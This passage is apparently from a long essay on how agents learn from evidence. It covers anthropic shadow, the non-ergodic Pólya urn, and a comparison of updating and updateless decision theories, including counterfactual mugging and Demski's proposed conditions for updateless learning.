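The last factor is 1 if there was no eruption and Q if there was one. It doesn't depend on P, so it cancels when the agent compares two values of P. A record without an eruption then roughly halves the odds on P = 0.5 against P = 0.01, just as it would if everyone always survived. *Against Anthropic Shadow* illustrates this with a planet where catastrophes tend to change the colour of the sky. Observers under a blue sky will on average have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But once they know their planet's history, the colour of the sky gives them no further evidence about the rate.

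The critics' agent starts with a prior over all histories, including those in which it never exists, and then learns that it survived. The other agent's prior already assumes survival, so it gives a record without an eruption a probability of (1 − P)/(1 − P + PQ). This is 0.91 for P = 0.5 and 0.999 for P = 0.01, so the clean record hardly changes its opinion. The critics' approach treats survival like any other fact, which is the more natural reading of conditioning. But every observation comes from a survivor, so no observation could show which prior was right.

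Even those who accept the anthropic shadow can learn something about how common catastrophes are from when our civilisation arose. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out that we should expect to find ourselves on a surviving planet however common cosmic catastrophes are. It then argues that if they were very common, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours did, because few planets would have lasted this long.

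Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use similar reasoning to test their bounds on the extinction rate. They suppose that early humans had to pass some step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. If this step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is. This is because, if the extinction rate were high, the few lineages that passed the step would have done so unusually early and would now observe a short history.

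The bound fails if observers need a long, fixed time to develop. If that takes exactly 195,000 years, every observer's history is at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years of our 200,000 carry any information about the extinction rate. The agent with the Gamma(1, 1) prior would then put the rate at about one in 5,000 instead of one in 200,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because biological and cultural change always involves some chance. That judgment about how observers arise is sensible, but we know of only one case.

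### A single history out of many

An agent may also see only one run of a process that could have gone many ways. In a *Pólya urn*, you draw a ball at random and return it along with another of the same colour. A few extra reds at the start make red more common from then on. In every run the share of red balls settles to a limit, but the limit differs from run to run. The process is *non-ergodic*, because you can't learn the probabilities governing all the possible histories from a single history, however long.

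Suppose the urn started with either one ball of each colour or two of each. If it started with one of each, every limit between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If it started with two of each, the limit has density 6x(1 − x), which favours shares near one half. Once we know x, the order of the draws carries no further information about how the urn began, since in both cases it is the order we would get by tossing a coin with bias x. So an agent that watches forever multiplies its odds on the second urn by

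6x(1 − x)

This factor is never more than 1.5, so no run can strongly support the second urn. A lopsided limit can count strongly against it, though, since the factor is 0.06 at x = 0.01.

Two agents watch an endless run of draws in which the share of red settles at one half. The first agent's probability that the urn started with two balls of each colour, rather than one, rises from 0.1 to 0.14, and the second's rises from 0.9 to 0.93. They agree completely about future draws from this run. Someone then offers them a ticket that pays a dollar if a fresh run, started from the same initial contents, settles below 10 percent or above 90 percent red. The chance of this is 20 percent if the urn started with one ball of each colour and 5.6 percent if it started with two. The ticket is therefore worth about 18 cents to the first agent and 7 cents to the second, so only the first buys it at 12 cents.

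The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't cover this bet, because the bet is about a different stream from the one the agents are watching. It would help to watch new runs, rather than more draws from the old one. If the urn started with two balls of each colour, each complete run multiplies the odds in favour of that by about 1.13 (the geometric mean). The first agent, who began with odds of 9 to 1 against it, would typically need about 18 runs to reach even odds.

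The physicist Ole Peters has made the word "ergodicity" familiar in economics with an argument about how wealth grows. He considers gambles such as one that raises a player's wealth by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by 40 percent on tails. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 percent per toss, yet a single player who keeps betting everything will almost certainly be ruined, because one head and one tail together leave 90 percent of the original sum. Peters concludes that people should attend to growth over time instead of the average over players. The agents watching the urn disagree about the probabilities, but Peters's gambler already knows them and so has no prior to wash out.

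Many processes outside the laboratory can't be rerun. In 2007 Weitzman extended Geweke's example to an economy whose growth follows a non-ergodic process. He regards that version as more relevant to climate change than the simpler model he published in 2009. The history of life on Earth is also a single run. Ćirković argues that Earth's past can't show how often catastrophes strike habitable planets in general, but that astronomers can find out more by studying other planetary systems. The nearby star Tau Ceti, for example, may have about ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun has, so any Earth-like planet there has probably suffered many more impacts.

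## How much of the difference between updating and updateless agents remains

The town beside the river and the agents watching the urn update on everything they see, but their priors still affect what they do. The table compares failures like these with what an updateless agent with the same prior would do.

| Situation | Updating agent | Updateless, no cross-branch payoffs | Updateless, with cross-branch payoffs |
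|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss with a known result | Prior stops mattering | Same | Prior odds of heads can still decide the act |
| Infinite die, Freedman's prior | Becomes certain of a false die | Same | Same mistake from rolls that linked branches share |
| Patients lost to follow-up | Conditional prior can decide the treatment | Same | Branch odds can matter as well |
| Survey with a million cells | Needs millions of tests | Same | Also ignores tests that tell linked branches apart |
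| Untried option | Never tries it if the prior is too low | Same | Payoffs elsewhere can raise or lower the threshold |
| Possible trap | Prior decides whether to risk it | Same | May enter a known trap for a gain elsewhere |
| Flood that has not happened yet | Prior matters until floods come | Same | May act for a flood-free branch even after a flood |
| Urn seen in one run | New runs would correct the prior | Same | New runs help only if linked branches share them |

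When the payoff in one branch doesn't depend on what the agent would do in another, the best policy consists of the acts an updating agent would choose. Every failure of priors to wash out therefore affects updating and updateless agents equally, and gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

All of the failures remain when an act in one branch affects the payoff in another. An updateless agent interprets evidence found in both branches just as an updating agent would, mistakes included, and leaves out only the evidence that distinguishes the branches. Leaving out that evidence can occasionally help, as in the example where everyone's chance of saying yes is one half. There, an agent that updates gives the true theory a prior probability of 61 percent but comes to favour more complicated theories as the data accumulate, so a choice that still depended on the starting odds would be better.

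The coin toss is the only row in which the updating agent has no problem. The size of the gap between updating and updateless agents depends on how much weight that row should get.

### The argument for a narrow gap

In the trial with lost patients, one agent keeps the existing treatment and the other adopts the new one, no matter how many patients join. In counterfactual mugging, two updateless agents with different priors can also choose differently, even though both have seen the coin.

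The choice in the trial depends on the conditional prior p(θ | φ), and the choice in the mugging depends on the ratio P(heads)/P(tails). Incoming data never revise either one. If we already accept that updating agents can depend on a conditional prior forever, updateless agents are just one more of many cases where the prior has a permanent effect.

An updating agent that never tries a good option is maximising its expected reward by its own prior, and so is an updateless agent that pays Omega. It would be odd to excuse one for this reason and not the other.

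A defender of the narrow gap could go further and say that branch weights aren't really beliefs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, suggest thinking of an updateless agent as maximising the total welfare of its possible selves, with weights that express how much it cares about each. We don't expect evidence about a coin to change how much one person cares about another. An updating agent that knew the coin had landed tails, but cared about a counterpart in the heads branch, would pay too.

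This doesn't fit where the weights came from, though, because the agent took them from its opinion about a coin. Unlike concern for someone else, that opinion can be factually wrong, and if it is, the agent's policy of paying can lose money on average.

Acting on branch weights is often harmless because the agent has good evidence for them. *UDT1.01*, a series of posts by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor (2024), gives an example from a party game with hidden roles. The researcher Scott Garrabrant refuses to say whether he is the werewolf, even when he is a villager, because answering only as a villager would give him away when he is the werewolf. Suppose a player is the werewolf in one game out of four, and refusing loses 1 point as a villager but saves 4 as the werewolf. Refusing then gains 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points on average. If the player were the werewolf in only one game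 out of ten, refusing would lose 0.5 points on average.

A villager who has looked at his card still acts on the odds of being dealt a different one. But anyone can count the cards, so players with different initial opinions will soon agree on those odds. (Refusing may also help in later games with the same friends, which would give an updating agent a reason to do it.)

In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a reader defended something like the view that the gap is narrow. An updating agent might never eat apples because it thinks a god who never intervenes on Earth will likely reward people after death for not eating them. The reader asked how this differs in principle from an updateless agent that refuses Omega for the sake of a reward in another branch, and suggested that a reasonable prior would solve both problems.

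### The argument for a wide gap

Demski replied that updateless agents have the apple problem too, and that their additional problem is harder to fix. An updating agent can find evidence against the god. Suppose it gives the god a probability of one in a thousand, and the reward would be worth 10,000 times as much as a lifetime of apples. The expected reward for abstaining is then worth ten lifetimes of apples, so the agent abstains. If it later finds evidence that is 100 times more likely if there is no such god, the expected reward falls to about a tenth of a lifetime of apples, and it starts eating them. In Lizard World, the inhabitants reward agents for updating. An updateless agent on Earth already has the strongest possible evidence, since it knows that there are no lizards around it, but it still does what they would reward.

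The comparison with the lost patients also fails here, because the agents in the trial lack evidence that they would use if they had it. Suppose the doctors could trace every lost patient before choosing a treatment for the next 10,000. Under its prior, the first agent would expect this to produce 240 more successes, because it would switch treatments if the new one turned out to have succeeded for more than 60 percent of the lost patients. The second agent would expect 216 more. Both therefore have a reason to look for the evidence that would end their disagreement. The updateless agent facing Omega can already see that the coin landed tails, and more proof of this would not help it.

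An updating agent's prior usually persists only in complicated problems, such as those where the unknown has infinitely many parts or where testing an option means giving up reward. The updateless agent's prior persists even in a problem with just two outcomes, both of which it understands perfectly.

Sometimes even good evidence about the coin's bias makes no difference. The agent with a flat prior refused to pay after 100 practice tosses because Omega took those tosses into account too. But *Understanding Trust* describes another version in which Omega considers every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen. If the final toss lands heads, Omega pays $10,000 with a probability equal to the total prior probability of all the series after which the agent would have paid.

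Let e be the series of 100 tails. A policy of paying after e now gains 0.5 × $10,000 × P(e), because the final toss has an even chance of landing heads when we average over all the biases. The policy costs at most $100 × P(e), so the agent pays. It would also pay after a million tails. According to Demski and colleagues, the agent behaves as if it had updated on some information exactly when Omega's reasoning updates on it too. Collecting more data therefore won't make the agent act on it.

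The problem can also arise without a predictor. In the comments on his post, Demski describes an agent that doesn't know whether rainbows or puppies matter. It gives each a probability of one half and will find out before it acts. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies do. Following the evidence is worth 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows, so an updateless agent follows the evidence.

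Now suppose that if rainbows matter, rainbows made in the world where puppies matter count just as much, and likewise for puppies. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if rainbows matter and nothing if puppies do, for an average of 100. Following the evidence is still worth 95, so the updateless agent makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies matter. An updating agent would make puppies. Demski calls hypotheses like these "nosy neighbors". They are strange, but a broad prior contains many strange hypotheses.

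A realistic agent may also start with a very poor prior. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent's early beliefs about mathematical questions can be almost anything, because it hasn't yet had time to work out what follows from what it knows. An updating agent can think for longer and act on its improved beliefs, whereas an updateless agent that fixed its policy at the start would keep acting on the poor ones.

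The gap can still be overstated. Better data would have come too late to help the 75-year-old patient, as they do for an agent already in a trap. Demski also withdrew part of his claim after a reader objected that lizards with opposite tastes might cancel out. He now says there will probably be many situations in which other possibilities influence the agent more than what it knows about its own branch, unless someone designs the prior to prevent this. That is weaker than saying the agent won't learn, but no similar claim is true of updating agents, which may have too little evidence or misread it but don't set aside what they know.

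### Assuming no traps and assuming bounded entanglement

Demski compares the updateless agent's difficulty with the more familiar problem of traps. To prove that an updating agent will learn to act well, theorists often assume that its environment contains no traps. Nobody thinks this is true of the real world, but if any untried act might be fatal, it may not be rational to explore at all. Demski suggests that updateless agents need a similar assumption. He uses *entanglement* to mean that one branch's payoffs depend on acts in another. If one branch can stay entangled with another forever, the agent may never learn, so we could study updateless learning by assuming that entanglement is bounded.

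How tight would the bound have to be? Let h be the history the agent has observed. Suppose that the choice of act after h can change the payoffs in all other branches by at most ε in total, weighted by their prior probabilities. The agent will accept a loss of L in its own branch only if P(h) × L is no more than ε, so

L ≤ ε / P(h)

If h includes 100 tosses of a fair coin, P(h) is at most 8 × 10^−31. To be sure of losing no more than a dollar, the agent would need ε to be below 10^−30 dollars. The more the agent has observed, the less probable its exact history was, so a smaller payoff in other histories can outweigh what it would gain by acting on everything it knows.

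This is less alarming if the agent's prior favours simple hypotheses. A hypothesis about lizards who care only about what happens after one particular series of 100 tosses must specify that series, so it is about as improbable as the series itself. Demski notes that the lizards might instead reward behaviour in many worlds, so the hypothesis wouldn't need to single out Earth. But if utility is bounded, the reward for behaviour on Earth would then be smaller. He adds that this protection may fail if the lizards reward only agents that refuse such offers in every world.

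*UDT1.01* gives a more general reason to expect that some restriction is necessary. No method can learn to do well in every environment, and environments that respond to an agent's whole policy are an especially large class. Suppose an agent sees one of two observations at each step, chooses between two acts, and does this for ten steps. It could meet 1,023 different histories before its last act, so it has 2^1,023, or about 10^308, possible policies. For each policy, some environment rewards it and punishes all the others. The agent experiences only one sequence of observations, so it can't find out by trial and error what it should have done after the others. Diffractor concludes that progress requires limiting the environments to a class with more structure.

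So both kinds of learner need an assumption that may be false. But there are other ways to deal with traps, such as asking a mentor who already knows which acts are dangerous and updating on the answer. A mentor could tell the updateless agent that there are no lizards on Earth, but the agent already knows that. As Demski points out, feedback about the value of its acts doesn't reduce the prior weight of the lizard hypothesis.

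An imagined critic in Demski's post objects that bounding entanglement in the prior means advising people to be deluded, unless reality is bounded in the same way. Demski concedes for the sake of argument that reality doesn't rule out Lizard World or an Omega who keeps coming back, but he suspects the bound could come from the agent's own limits. Entanglement depends on the agent's belief that someone is predicting it accurately, and an agent with finite computing power can hold only finitely many such beliefs at a time. This argument seems too weak on its own, because the weekly mugging needs only one coin and one predictor to keep the agent paying forever.

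### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two conditions that would let an updateless agent learn. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be what P₀ would become after updating on the first n observations.

*Eventual Learning* changes the agent so that at time t it chooses its policy using P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit, such as t/10 rounded down. If Omega comes every week to collect on the same coin, the agent sees the result in week 1 but doesn't update on it until week 10, so it pays $900 over the first nine weeks and then stops. If the coin lands heads only once in a thousand tosses and the agent thought it was fair, the policy loses about $810 on average in total, instead of $90 a week forever. But if Omega tosses a new fair coin every week, the agent never updates on the latest toss in time to refuse, so it keeps paying and keeps the benefit of being updateless.

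The condition doesn't specify how fast f should grow. With f(t) = t the agent is an ordinary updating agent, which Demski doesn't want, but a very slow f would let an early mistake last for centuries. Another reader objected that no choice of when to update is safe in general, because someone might punish exactly the updates the agent makes. Demski accepts this and hopes only to get some of the gains from updatelessness without sacrificing too much in any branch.

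Eventual Learning also makes the agent disagree with its later self. In week 1 it still thinks paying forever is the best policy, so it would like to bind itself to keep paying after week 10. Demski replied to this objection in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents avoid the same problem. *Understanding Trust* has since proved that they do if they choose their whole policy at once and payoffs depend only on their outward behavior, not on how they reach their decisions. Under these conditions, they never strictly prefer to modify themselves.

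The theorem strengthens the critic's case against updating, but it also means that an updateless agent with a bad prior has no incentive to repair itself. The paper's results for agents that choose one act at a time need stronger assumptions. One assumption is that the agent can estimate the value of its best choice about as well as if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move.

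*Learning-UDT* keeps the agent updateless and restricts the prior instead. For every n, there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to Pₙ. This includes P₀, so the same acts must eventually be best under the original prior and all its updated versions. This is always true if there are no cross-branch payoffs, and it is also true if Omega tosses a new fair coin each week, since paying is eventually best under every Pₙ. It is false if Omega keeps using the same coin, because paying is best every week under P₀ and refusing is best under P₁. Learning-UDT therefore allows any number of muggings, as long as each old observation eventually stops mattering to other branches.

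Demski also considers treating the branches as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent starts with $500. If it pays k times, it ends up with $500 − $100 × k in the tails branch and $500 + $10,000 × k in the heads branch. Under a standard bargaining rule, the agent maximises the product of these amounts, so it pays twice. But an ordinary updateless agent would do the same if it had a prior of one half and valued money logarithmically. With a prior of 0.9 for heads, that agent would pay four times. The limit on payments therefore comes from how the agent values money, and the prior matters as much as before. Demski calls the bargaining idea "hand-wavy", and another difficulty is that the tails branch gets nothing in return for paying.

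Demski leaves it as an open problem whether a prior can be broad enough to learn about arbitrary decision problems, including counterfactual muggings, and still satisfy Learning-UDT. He thinks Diffractor has made some progress on it. He uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that an updateless agent can easily fail to learn, and doesn't claim that rational agents must satisfy it. A reviewer of the post proposes that agents keep to their priors about physical events but learn about logic. The reviewer expects a formal version of this to imply something like Eventual Learning, but hasn't proved it.
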